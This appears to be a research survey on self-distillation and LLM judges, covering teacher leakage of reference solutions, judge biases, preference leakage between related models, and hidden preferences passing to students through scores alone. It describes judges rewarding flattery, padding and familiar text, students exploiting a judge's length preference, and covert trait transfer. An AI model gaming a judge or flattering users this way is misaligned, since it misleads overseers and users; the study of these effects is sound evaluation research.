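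In chemistry, the same change in style seems to help. Hübotter and colleagues compare a wrong 5,549-token GRPO answer, which contains "wait" 25 times and repeats itself, with a correct 764-token answer from self-distillation. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and maths to the variety of problems. The chemistry questions come from six main types that appear in both training and testing, while the student models in maths were tested on new kinds of problem. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B trained with self-distillation quickly mastered sets of up to 128 maths problems, with much shorter answers. With 512 problems, it did worse than with GRPO, even on the training set.

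They also found that letting the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's made matters worse, because the teacher becomes more confident as the student does. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming tests, however, a slowly changing teacher did slightly better than a frozen one. The best choice may depend on whether doubt is useful for the task.

Zhao and colleagues report gains on maths, which are harder to reconcile with these losses. Their rollouts were short, they trained for only 100 steps, and they capped how much any one token could add to the training loss. They introduced the cap because the teacher and student differed mostly in style. In their 8B model, the average divergence was 0.79 on style words and 0.06 on mathematical ones. The style words include eight of the ten that Kim and colleagues counted. The teacher also used Qwen's thinking mode while the student did not, so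 it may have encouraged some expressions of doubt. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Other evidence suggests the losses are not unusual. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* tested five Qwen3 and OLMo models and found relative drops of up to 17% on maths competitions. Small changes in either direction may be noise, though. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that one AIME question is worth more than three points, and that scores from two random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points.

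### References to a solution that isn't there

The bias is easiest to see when a student's output refers to information the student wasn't given. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed these openings, but they call this a heuristic fix. It wouldn't prevent a similar reference later in the answer.

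In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw students refer to "the given solution" when answering competition problems that came with no solution. They also compared how much three kinds of information helped the teacher and the student. The teacher column gives the share of 725 training problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, and the last column gives the student's AIME 2025 score after training.

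| Extra information | Teacher (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 66 |
| Full solution | 95.9 | 56 |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4 | 56 |
| List of subproblems | 99.2 | 63 |

A better-informed teacher did not produce a better student in this test. The drops were only one to three AIME problems, so the ranking of the three formats is uncertain.

To see what the teacher was encouraging, Du and colleagues had it continue from tokens where it strongly disagreed with the student. The extra information in this test was a text diagram of the solution's steps. Within 16 tokens, the continuations contained 64 signs of a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and 507 explicit references to the diagram. The diagram's unusual name may have made such references more common, or at least easier to count. Even so, strong disagreement was a poor sign of useful feedback in this test, although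 the 3% of tokens with the largest disagreements accounted for more than half of the total disagreement.

Their remedy shows the teacher only the steps that the student has already reached and the ones that come next. It also measures how surprising the student finds the teacher's short continuation. If $L$ is the average surprise per token and $\beta$ is the preferred level, the feedback gets the weight

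$$w = \frac{L}{\beta}\, e^{1 - L/\beta}.$$

The weight is 1 when $L = \beta$ and 0.09 when $L = 5\beta$. In an audit of about 15,000 very surprising continuations, 91% of those with $L$ of at least 4 were leaks that depended on the hidden information. On four maths competitions, student models solved 72.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than with standard self-distillation.

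*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the full solution with a description of the goal, the constraints and one path through the problem. Its method had the highest overall accuracy of those compared, on models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The solution's content may matter less than it seems. Du and colleagues describe a related method that shows the teacher a worked example from a different problem and keeps much of the gain. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) concludes that the extra information doesn't need to be checked. If so, part of what the student learns is a way of working that the extra text brings out, which could include bad habits.

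### Feedback aligned with the student's steps

Seeing a correct solution can also lead the teacher to penalise correct work. Suppose the student starts solving 3(x − 2) = 12 by expanding the bracket, but the reference solution divides both sides by 3 first. A teacher that has seen the reference assigns more probability to "x − 2 = 4" and less to the student's "3x", even though the student's step is correct.

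Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, avoid this by having a critic model, QwQ-32B, rewrite the student's answer. The critic receives the reference solution and the student's numbered steps. It copies the correct steps word for word and repairs the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The teacher then scores the student's original answer with the corrected version in its context.

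The student was Qwen3-1.7B, which trained on 282 difficult maths problems. On 30 others, with 12 answers to each, the results in percent were:

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer right | At least one answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Self-distillation with reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Self-distillation with step-by-step critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

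The critique beats the reference solution by four problems in the middle column and one in the last. Kara and Ersoy also picked the best checkpoint for each measure using these same 30 problems, which tends to inflate the scores. An advantage for the critique is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Their examples of individual answers support the explanation better. When the teacher saw the reference solution, it penalised nearly every token of a fully correct answer. When it saw the critique, it rewarded correct steps and penalised the tokens around a mistake. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the critique works because language models tend to copy text in their context. When the critic said that a step was correct without repeating it, the teacher still penalised the step.

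Copying has its own risk. If the critic approves a wrong step, the mistake enters the teacher's context and the teacher will reinforce it. Hübotter and colleagues found something similar when they showed the teacher the student's whole failed attempt. The teacher's new programs then produced the same output as the failed one 30.0% of the time, up from 10.1%, and the trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Correct attempts can also cause problems. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports that when the teacher sees a correct answer sampled from the model, the model's own biases shape the teacher's feedback. The student's answers become less varied, so extra attempts help less.

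The critic is also a larger outside model, which self-distillation was meant to avoid. If QwQ-32B consistently misjudges some kind of step, the student can learn that error from the critique.

### Rubrics in place of a judge

Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single correct solution to show the teacher. Developers often write a rubric (a checklist of weighted criteria) for each such prompt and have an LLM judge score answers against it. In the Scale AI study *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) instead give the rubric to the teacher copy, so training needs no judge. In their setup, GRPO would have required about a million judge calls for the medical prompts alone.

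Adding the rubric to the teacher's prompt raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on medical questions from 33% to 78%. The students recovered roughly a fifth of such gains. The reasoning models sometimes referred to the rubric in their reasoning even when told not to, so Rezaei and colleagues left the reasoning out of the loss. That improved results by two to four points.

The next table gives the average gain across four Qwen models, in percentage points, calculated from the individual results. The training prompts came from RubricHub, not from the other two benchmarks.

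| Test | GRPO with a judge | Rubric-guided self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| RubricHub, science | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The two methods are about equal overall, which is all Rezaei and colleagues claim. Their main comparison used GPT-4o mini as the judge. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better than self-distillation in some settings.

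Removing the judge removes one source of bias, because a rubric-guided student only moves towards a fixed distribution and has no judge's score to exploit. The Qwen-2.5 models wrote much longer answers under GRPO, while with self-distillation the 7B model reached its best quality at about half the length. This is consistent with the judge favouring long answers, though GRPO could have lengthened them for other reasons.

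The rubric's own bias remains. If a rubric gives points for every possible side effect, the teacher will favour long lists of side effects, and so will the student. RubricHub comes from work on generating rubrics automatically, so some of its rubrics' biases may come from a language model. In medicine, self-distillation gained more than GRPO on RubricHub's questions and less on HealthBench, as one would expect if the students had partly learned biases specific to RubricHub's rubrics. The science results don't show this pattern, and most of the scores come from single training runs.

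The method also adds a bias that a separate judge would not have, because the model interprets the rubric itself. A model told to "acknowledge uncertainty" might attach a stock disclaimer to every answer. Without a second model to check that interpretation, the frozen teacher would then reward the disclaimer throughout training.

A judge still influences which version of the student is kept. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the answers every 50 steps and chose the checkpoint with the best RubricHub score. The judge's preferences have far less influence here than they would if it supplied a reward for every update, but they can still determine which of two similarly good checkpoints is chosen.

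## A judge related to the model that wrote the training data

An LLM judge can be used at two points in distillation. It can choose or score the answers a student trains on, so its preferences affect the student's weights. It can also grade the finished student, as GPT-5.4 did when Rezaei and colleagues chose their checkpoints, so its preferences affect how good the developer thinks the student is. Developers often take both the training text and the grades from one model family. The grades are then a poor check on the text, because the judge may reward the same habits the student learned from it.

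### What judges prefer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) catalogued twelve biases in 18 judges and reward models in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started from pairs of answers that people had ranked, then changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict. For three of the judges, the table gives the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. The last column shows a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 (the Llama version), which scores answers one at a time, so some tests don't apply to it.

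| Change to the comparison | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer is longer | 11.2 | 41.2 | 15.5 |
| Worse answer has attractive formatting | 22.1 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| Worse answer cites authorities | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| Worse answer sounds more confident | 5.9 | 17.7 | 6.3 |
| Worse answer flatters or agrees with the user | 8.1 | 26.9 | 13.7 |
| Worse answer has an emotional tone | 5.5 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
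| Worse answer adds specific-looking details | 1.7 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Better answer mentions the writer's gender | 10.3 | 21.7 | 15.2 |
| Better answer mentions the writer's race | 12.7 | 29.5 | 21.1 |
| A note claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5 | 21.7 | – |
| A phrase suggesting second thoughts precedes the worse answer | 11.9 | 7.1 | – |
| Worse answer comes first | 9.6 | 45.8 | – |

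Across all 18 judges, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned for judging. Some of these reversals are ordinary inconsistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

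All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges have different weaknesses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and subtracted the share of verdicts that change when a judge sees the same prompt twice. After this correction, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024. All five newer judges penalised padding. An emotional tone still swayed them, and so did an invented citation. Adding one to the better answer often made that answer lose, which may be sound judgment, since the citation was fake.

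Longer answers can still rank higher, though. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2026 answer 620 questions submitted by doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The two results are compatible, because a longer medical answer probably contains more useful information, whereas padding adds none.

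Judges also differ in how they weigh the same feature. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight judges with researchers on about 12,000 pairs of scientific answers. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than the other, its chance of being preferred fell by 3.5 percentage points with the researchers, 2.1 with Llama and 12.8 with a Skywork model trained for judging. Gemma and Qwen showed no clear effect. A student that learned from the Skywork judge's choices would probably cite less than one that learned from Gemma's.

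### Familiar text

A judge's preference for its own answers is difficult to measure, because the answers may really be better. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. If $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to an answer that model $j$ wrote, the bias is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j.$$

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer. Telling them made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

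Simple win rates would have given a different result because they don't account for how other judges ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but the other judges usually put them first too. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of rivals, but still placed them 0.73 places higher than the rest of the panel did. The doctors are still checking the answers, so it's unclear who is right when the judges disagree.

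Judges also favor answers from models related to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested four older model families and never gave a judge its own text. An answer still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from judges of other families. One likely reason is that same-family text is more familiar to the judge. Judges gave the tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability they gave those in other answers, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, and something else could make text both easier to predict and more appealing.

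If judges do favor familiar text, a teacher that later serves as the judge would tend to overrate its own student. Off-policy distillation should make the student's text familiar to the teacher, even when the two models share no weights.

### The preference leakage experiment

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, February 2025) found that a student's grades are inflated when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text, an effect it calls preference leakage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, which gave six students. They started from the base versions because an instruction-tuned model might already have learned from some other model's text.

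They then compared students of the same base model in pairs, on 500 difficult questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0. Let $W_j(i)$ be the share of comparisons that judge $j$ awards to the student of model $i$, and let $\bar{W}(i)$ be the average of that share over the two judges in the pair. The leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_i(i) - \bar{W}(i)}{\bar{W}(i)} + \frac{W_j(j) - \bar{W}(j)}{\bar{W}(j)}\right].$$

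Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, and its own judge's figure is 10 points above that average, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. When the students are about equally good, the score is roughly the number of percentage points a student's win rate changes when the judge changes. In one real case, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%, for a score of 18.4%.

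| Student | Pair of authors and judges | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1 | 18.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 |
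| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Every large score involves Gemini. If each judge favours its own student by a fixed amount and the two amounts add up, the Mistral averages imply about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for LLaMA. This model is crude, but a human check gave the same order. Three annotators compared answers to 100 of the questions, and Gemini was the most biased towards its students relative to their choices, while LLaMA was the least. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Gemini overrated its students, but weaker evidence that judges in general do.

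The score also doesn't measure how good the students are. Their answers stay the same when the judge changes, and a student that learned its teacher's layout may have learned useful skills too. But the developer can't tell from a related judge's grades how much of the improvement is real.

### How close the relationship has to be

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They first varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

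| Judge's relationship to the author | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Author is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Author is a student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series | 2.8 |

In the second and third rows, the Mistral students wrote the training text for new Mistral students, and GPT-4o and Gemini judged the result. The preference was almost as strong after this extra generation. So if an open model learned from the judge's family, a developer who trains on that model's text could have the problem without querying the judge.

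The last row is harder to interpret. Its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are more distantly related but presumably also weaker, and noisier verdicts would pull the score towards zero too.

Replacing part of the training text with human writing or with text from many other models reduced the leakage, roughly in proportion to the amount replaced. The researchers found no safe threshold. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the smallest students had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns little from its teacher beyond the features that recur in every answer, such as the format.

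Leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming questions, where several answers can be acceptable and the judge's preferences have more influence on the verdict.

### What the judge was responding to

The judges did not seem to recognise their students, doing about as well as guessing or worse when asked whether an answer came from one of them. But a small classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers evidently contained patterns that distinguished the students, though the judges couldn't use them to identify their own.

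To find out what the bias consisted of, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so Gemini 2.0 replaced it as judge. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with the original style removed, 9.8% with the format removed and 11.2% with the wording removed. The score for LLaMA and Gemini fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either style or format removed, and hardly changed with the wording removed.

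Surface features therefore explain a good part of the leakage. They may not explain all of it, though a rewriter can also miss some features and add its own.

Telling the judge to be fair doesn't appear to work. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on text from OpenAI models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 percentage points at first, 18.3 with a warning against bias and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Paraphrasing raised it to 18.7, which is hard to reconcile with the rewriting experiment.

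The best method, contextual calibration, reduced the bias to 7.3 points by estimating it on similar held-out comparisons and correcting for it. A developer would need some trusted comparisons to do the same.

### Does it still happen?

The 2026 results on self-preference suggest that the same risk exists with current judges, but neither Ansari and colleagues nor Awuni and colleagues trained student models. Repeating the original experiment with current models would show how large the leakage is now, which could easily be more or less than the old figures.

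Some recent studies find no family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) controlled for question difficulty and answer quality and found a remaining effect of at most 0.035 standard deviations for each of three families, well within chance. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite-4.2-30B, with an unrelated Gemma judge. Neither favoured the 8-billion-parameter model from its own family. The Qwen judge rated the Granite model's correctness more leniently than the Gemma judge did.

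The format of the test may explain part of the disagreement. Ansari and colleagues' judges had to put eight answers in strict order, which turns a slight preference into a change of rank, while the two null results come from scores. In Ansari and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. For training with GRPO, rank is probably more relevant than score, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. But both null studies corrected for each judge's general harshness, so the preference may be absent for some models and tasks.

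### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy is to average the verdicts of several judges from different companies, which works if their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested nine models from seven families, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their majority.

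If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges amounted to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

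The panel got 72.0% of the questions right and the best single judge 71.8%. The best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two similar datasets and a test of choosing the better of two answers, but a developer would need the right answers to know which judge was best.

Using judges from different companies helped little, since two judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Lukassen and colleagues similarly found that misleading cues tended to flip the verdicts of different kinds of judge on the same prompts. In Kohli's tests, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, excluding one unstable method. *Checking the Checkers* notes that another study got better results with a method that models the correlations, but that neither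 group tried its methods in reinforcement learning.

Panels can still reduce preference leakage, because one family has the bias and the others mostly lack it, so averaging dilutes it. In Ansari and colleagues' panel, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places towards its own answers moves those answers' average rank by only 2.94/8, or 0.37 places. Averaging would not reduce a preference for a certain tone that all the judges share.

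Leaving the related judge out is better still. *CoEval* (2026) describes a system that drops every judge from the same vendor as the model under test. Dropping these judges made no measurable difference in the paper's own evaluation, where the panel was already diverse.

This rule isn't enough for a distilled student, though. Li and colleagues' students were Mistral and Qwen models, so the rule would have kept GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA on the panel. A developer also has to know which family wrote the training text and exclude it. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to label the data and another for evaluation, but acknowledges that even this separation doesn't cover whatever the models learned in pre-training.

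Another option is to improve the judge itself. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, used a benchmark where the better-looking answer is always the worse one. Fifty open-weight judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, but a small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%. Part of that accuracy is easy to get, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a version trained on shuffled labels. The method needs human labels and access to the judge's activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

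### Students that learn from a judge's choices

In the cases so far, a model from the judge's family wrote the training text. There is much less evidence on students that learn only from a judge's verdicts. In one such test, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on human-written examples, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two answers to each prompt. The student learned from these choices through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

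The average leakage score was 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval), compared with 23.6% for training on written answers. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so sampling alone can move a difference between two win rates by 2 or 3 points, and the result there could be chance. The Arena-Hard result is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single pair of students. Showing an untrained model four of the teacher's answers in its prompt produced no leakage (−2.7%).

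A lower score makes sense here, because a choice between two answers contains much less information about the judge than a page of its writing. But a low score doesn't show that learning from a judge is safe, since the score counts only preferences on which the two judges differ. If GPT-4o and Gemini both prefer answers with bullet points, both students will use more bullet points and the leakage score will stay at zero. The Qwen models that wrote much longer answers when GPT-4o mini supplied their rewards may be an example of this.

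A better test would train students on different judges' choices between the same answers, then measure the length, formatting and tone of the students' answers directly instead of using the judges again. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test with a preference unrelated to the answers being scored.

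## A judge's hidden preference reaching the student through scores alone

In the number-sequence experiments, students learned from text that a biased teacher had written. The students in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* wrote their own answers, and the judge gave each one only a score. The answers also had no visible connection to the judge's preference, unlike the long or familiar answers that many judges favour.

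The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers with two decimal places, under rules that excluded animal names. The judge was a copy of the student that the researchers had biased towards one animal, either with a system prompt ("You love elephants…") or by fine-tuning. They then trained the student with GRPO for 80 steps on groups of eight lists.

The judge never wrote a verdict. Its score was the log-probability it gave to the student's list $c$ after the prompt $x$:

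$$r_J(c) = \log p_J(c \mid x).$$

Most developers ask a judge for a grade or a choice, so this setup is less typical than the paper's phrase "standard GRPO with an LLM judge" suggests. The signal is closer to that of on-policy distillation, except that the student gets only one total for the whole list, and the program doesn't subtract the student's own log-probabilities.

### Two judges for each comparison

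A student's animal preferences drift during this training for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. It learns the required format, for example, and writes more and more typical lists. The researchers therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts, one under a sloth-loving judge, say, and the other under a lemur-loving judge. They measured a student's preference as

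$$B = \log p(\text{sloth}) - \log p(\text{lemur}),$$

averaged over 40 sentences about a favourite animal. The judge's effect is half the difference between the two students' changes:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right).$$

In one setting with number lists, $B$ fell by 0.59 on average under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. The sloth judge's student seems to have learned the opposite of its judge's preference when compared with its own starting point, but it moved towards sloths relative to the lemur judge's student, with $S$ at 0.09.

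### Small shifts in 17 settings

The researchers tested 48 settings, which combined two students, two ways to bias the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because too few of the student's lists followed the rules before training. In each of the other 46, they trained between 8 and 28 pairs of students.

In 17 settings, the students' preference moved towards the judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of these results could be a false alarm. Six of the 17 settings used only numbers. All 17 had at least 16 pairs of students, while 11 of the settings without a clear result had only eight, so the shift may have occurred in more than 17.

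One of the 17 is not a clean case, because early in training 13% to 18% of that Qwen student's lists contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which the slug-loving judge scored more highly. The other results hold without it.

The shifts were small, with $S$ averaging 0.035 over the 17 settings and one near miss. The ratio of the two animals' probabilities therefore differed between paired students by a factor of $e^{2 \times 0.035}$, or about 1.07. If one student named each animal half the time, its partner would name the judge's favourite about 51.7% of the time. This shift is far smaller than the owl preference that GPT-4.1 nano picked up from a teacher's number lists.

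The researchers sampled answers in twelve settings and found that choices shifted in only two, by less than one percentage point per student. Neither shift was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### How a score for a list can move an animal preference

Let $k(c)$ be the amount by which a small step that makes list $c$ more likely also raises $B$. It is rarely exactly zero, because the same weights produce both lists and animal names. To a first approximation, one step under judge $J$ changes the preference by

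$$\Delta B_J \approx \eta \sum_c A_J(c)\, k(c),$$

where $A_J$ is the list's GRPO advantage (its standardised score within the group) and $\eta$ the step size. Taking half the difference between the two judges gives

$$S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\, k(c), \qquad d(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A_{\text{sloth}}(c) - A_{\text{lemur}}(c)\big).$$

Since $d$ averages zero within a group, this sum is the number of lists times the covariance of $d$ and $k$. A made-up group of four lists shows how it works:

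| List | Sloth judge's score | Lemur judge's score | Sloth advantage | Lemur advantage | $d$ | $k$ | $d \times k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −23 | −23 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −29 | −31 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −31 | −29 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −37 | −37 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With $\eta = 1$, the sloth judge changes $B$ by −6.6 and the lemur judge changes it by −7.4. Both students move towards lemurs, as in the real example, but half the difference between the two changes is 0.4 in favour of sloths. Lists 1 and 4 cause most of the movement, but the judges agree about them, so their effect cancels in the subtraction.

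The judges' disagreement over lists 2 and 3 matters only because those lists have different values of $k$. If both values were 1, $S$ would be zero. If the two values were swapped, $S$ would be −0.4, and the judge that prefers sloths would push its student towards lemurs.

### Four stages at which transfer can fail

The researchers divide the process into four stages. The preference must affect the judge's scores (emission), those scores must favour lists that move the student towards the preference (absorption), the effect must accumulate over training (transfer), and it must show in what the student says (behaviour).

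In 45 of the 46 settings, the judges' scores reflected their hidden preferences, and judges that preferred different animals disagreed more than judges that preferred the same animal. When scoring invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. When scoring numbers, they favoured larger or smaller ones depending on their animal, but this was unrelated to the animal's real size.

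These leanings come mostly from the prompt naming the animal, whatever attitude it expresses, so "hidden preference" overstates what the student picks up. The leanings largely survived changing "You love" to "You hate" in the prompts. In one Qwen setting, $S$ was +0.038 when the judges were told to love their animals and +0.053 when they were told to hate them, so the student of the judge told to hate otters moved towards otters. In another test, both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one the judge was told to like and which to dislike. The judges' scores then differed much less, and transfer was no longer clear ($p = 0.057$ over 48 pairs).

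Absorption, the correlation between $d$ and $k$ at the start of training, is a rough guide to transfer. Averaged over eight versions of each judge, it had a correlation of 0.49 with $S$ across 35 settings. But there were large exceptions, as these four settings show:

| Student, judge and lists | Animals | Absorption | $S$ | Clear transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted judge, words | warbler, slug | 0.33 | 0.074 | Yes |
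| Llama, prompted judge, numbers | shrew, cuttlefish | 0.42 | 0.007 | No |
| Llama, prompted judge, numbers | warbler, slug | 0.03 | 0.030 | Yes |
| Qwen, fine-tuned judge, numbers | sloth, lemur | −0.11 | 0.011 | Yes |

A rule based on absorption classified 57% of the settings correctly, fewer than the 61% it would get right by always predicting no transfer.

The main reason is that $k$ changes as the student changes. With $k$ recalculated at saved checkpoints, the formula gave the right direction for 59 of 60 stretches of training. With the starting values of $k$, it gave the right final direction for only 55 of 102 pairs of students, about what guessing would give.

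The last stage depends on details such as capital letters. For the Llama student with number lists, the sloth–lemur shift was twice as large as the warbler–slug shift. But only the warbler–slug shift extended to the capitalised singular word that starts a direct answer, and only for that pair did sampled choices seem to change.

This account has four stages, each of which can fail and some of which change during training, so it can fit almost any result after the fact. Predicting results for new traits is a better test.

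### Removing the difference between the judges

The researchers also tested whether the difference between the judges causes the effect. They had both judges score every list and trained each student on

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{own}} + r_{\text{other}}}{2} + \alpha\, \frac{r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the original score, and with $\alpha = 0$ both students get the same reward. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0 reduced $S$ from 0.073 to −0.034 in one of the two settings tested and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still moved about as far from their starting point and followed the rules as well as before.

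This is less informative than it sounds, because two students with the same reward should end up the same on average. In the harder test, which doubled the difference, $S$ rose to 0.118 in one setting and fell to 0.045 in the other. With eight pairs in each setting, neither change was statistically clear.

When the researchers replaced the scores with fixed values that kept only the order of the eight lists, $S$ hardly changed. A judge that only ranks answers could therefore pass on the same signal, if its ranking is fine enough to capture it.

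### Judges from other models

No setting showed clear transfer when the Qwen model judged the Llama student or the Llama model judged the Qwen student. The animal still influenced the judges' scores, but on different lists. Across lists, the difference between the two judges' scores had almost no correlation with the difference between the scores of judges built from the student's own model.

Most of these comparisons had only eight pairs of students, too few to rule out a small effect in any one setting. Pooling all 46 settings gives better evidence, with $S$ averaging 0.002 with the other family's judges and 0.016 with the student's own model. Judges with 8 billion parameters also produced no clear transfer in the eight settings tested, even when they came from the student's own family.

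This is reassuring for the many developers who use a larger or unrelated judge, but less so for those who use a copy of the student as the judge, as in some self-training methods.

### Labels on the student's own answers

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reported an earlier experiment that found larger effects with preference labels. A neutral Qwen2.5-7B student wrote five number lists per prompt. The judge, another copy of the model, calculated each list's log-probability twice, once with a system prompt about loving an animal and once with a neutral prompt. The list that gained the most log-probability from the animal prompt became the preferred answer, and the one that gained the least became the rejected answer.

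The researchers trained one student on these labels with DPO and another on the same labels reversed. They asked each student 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no difference.

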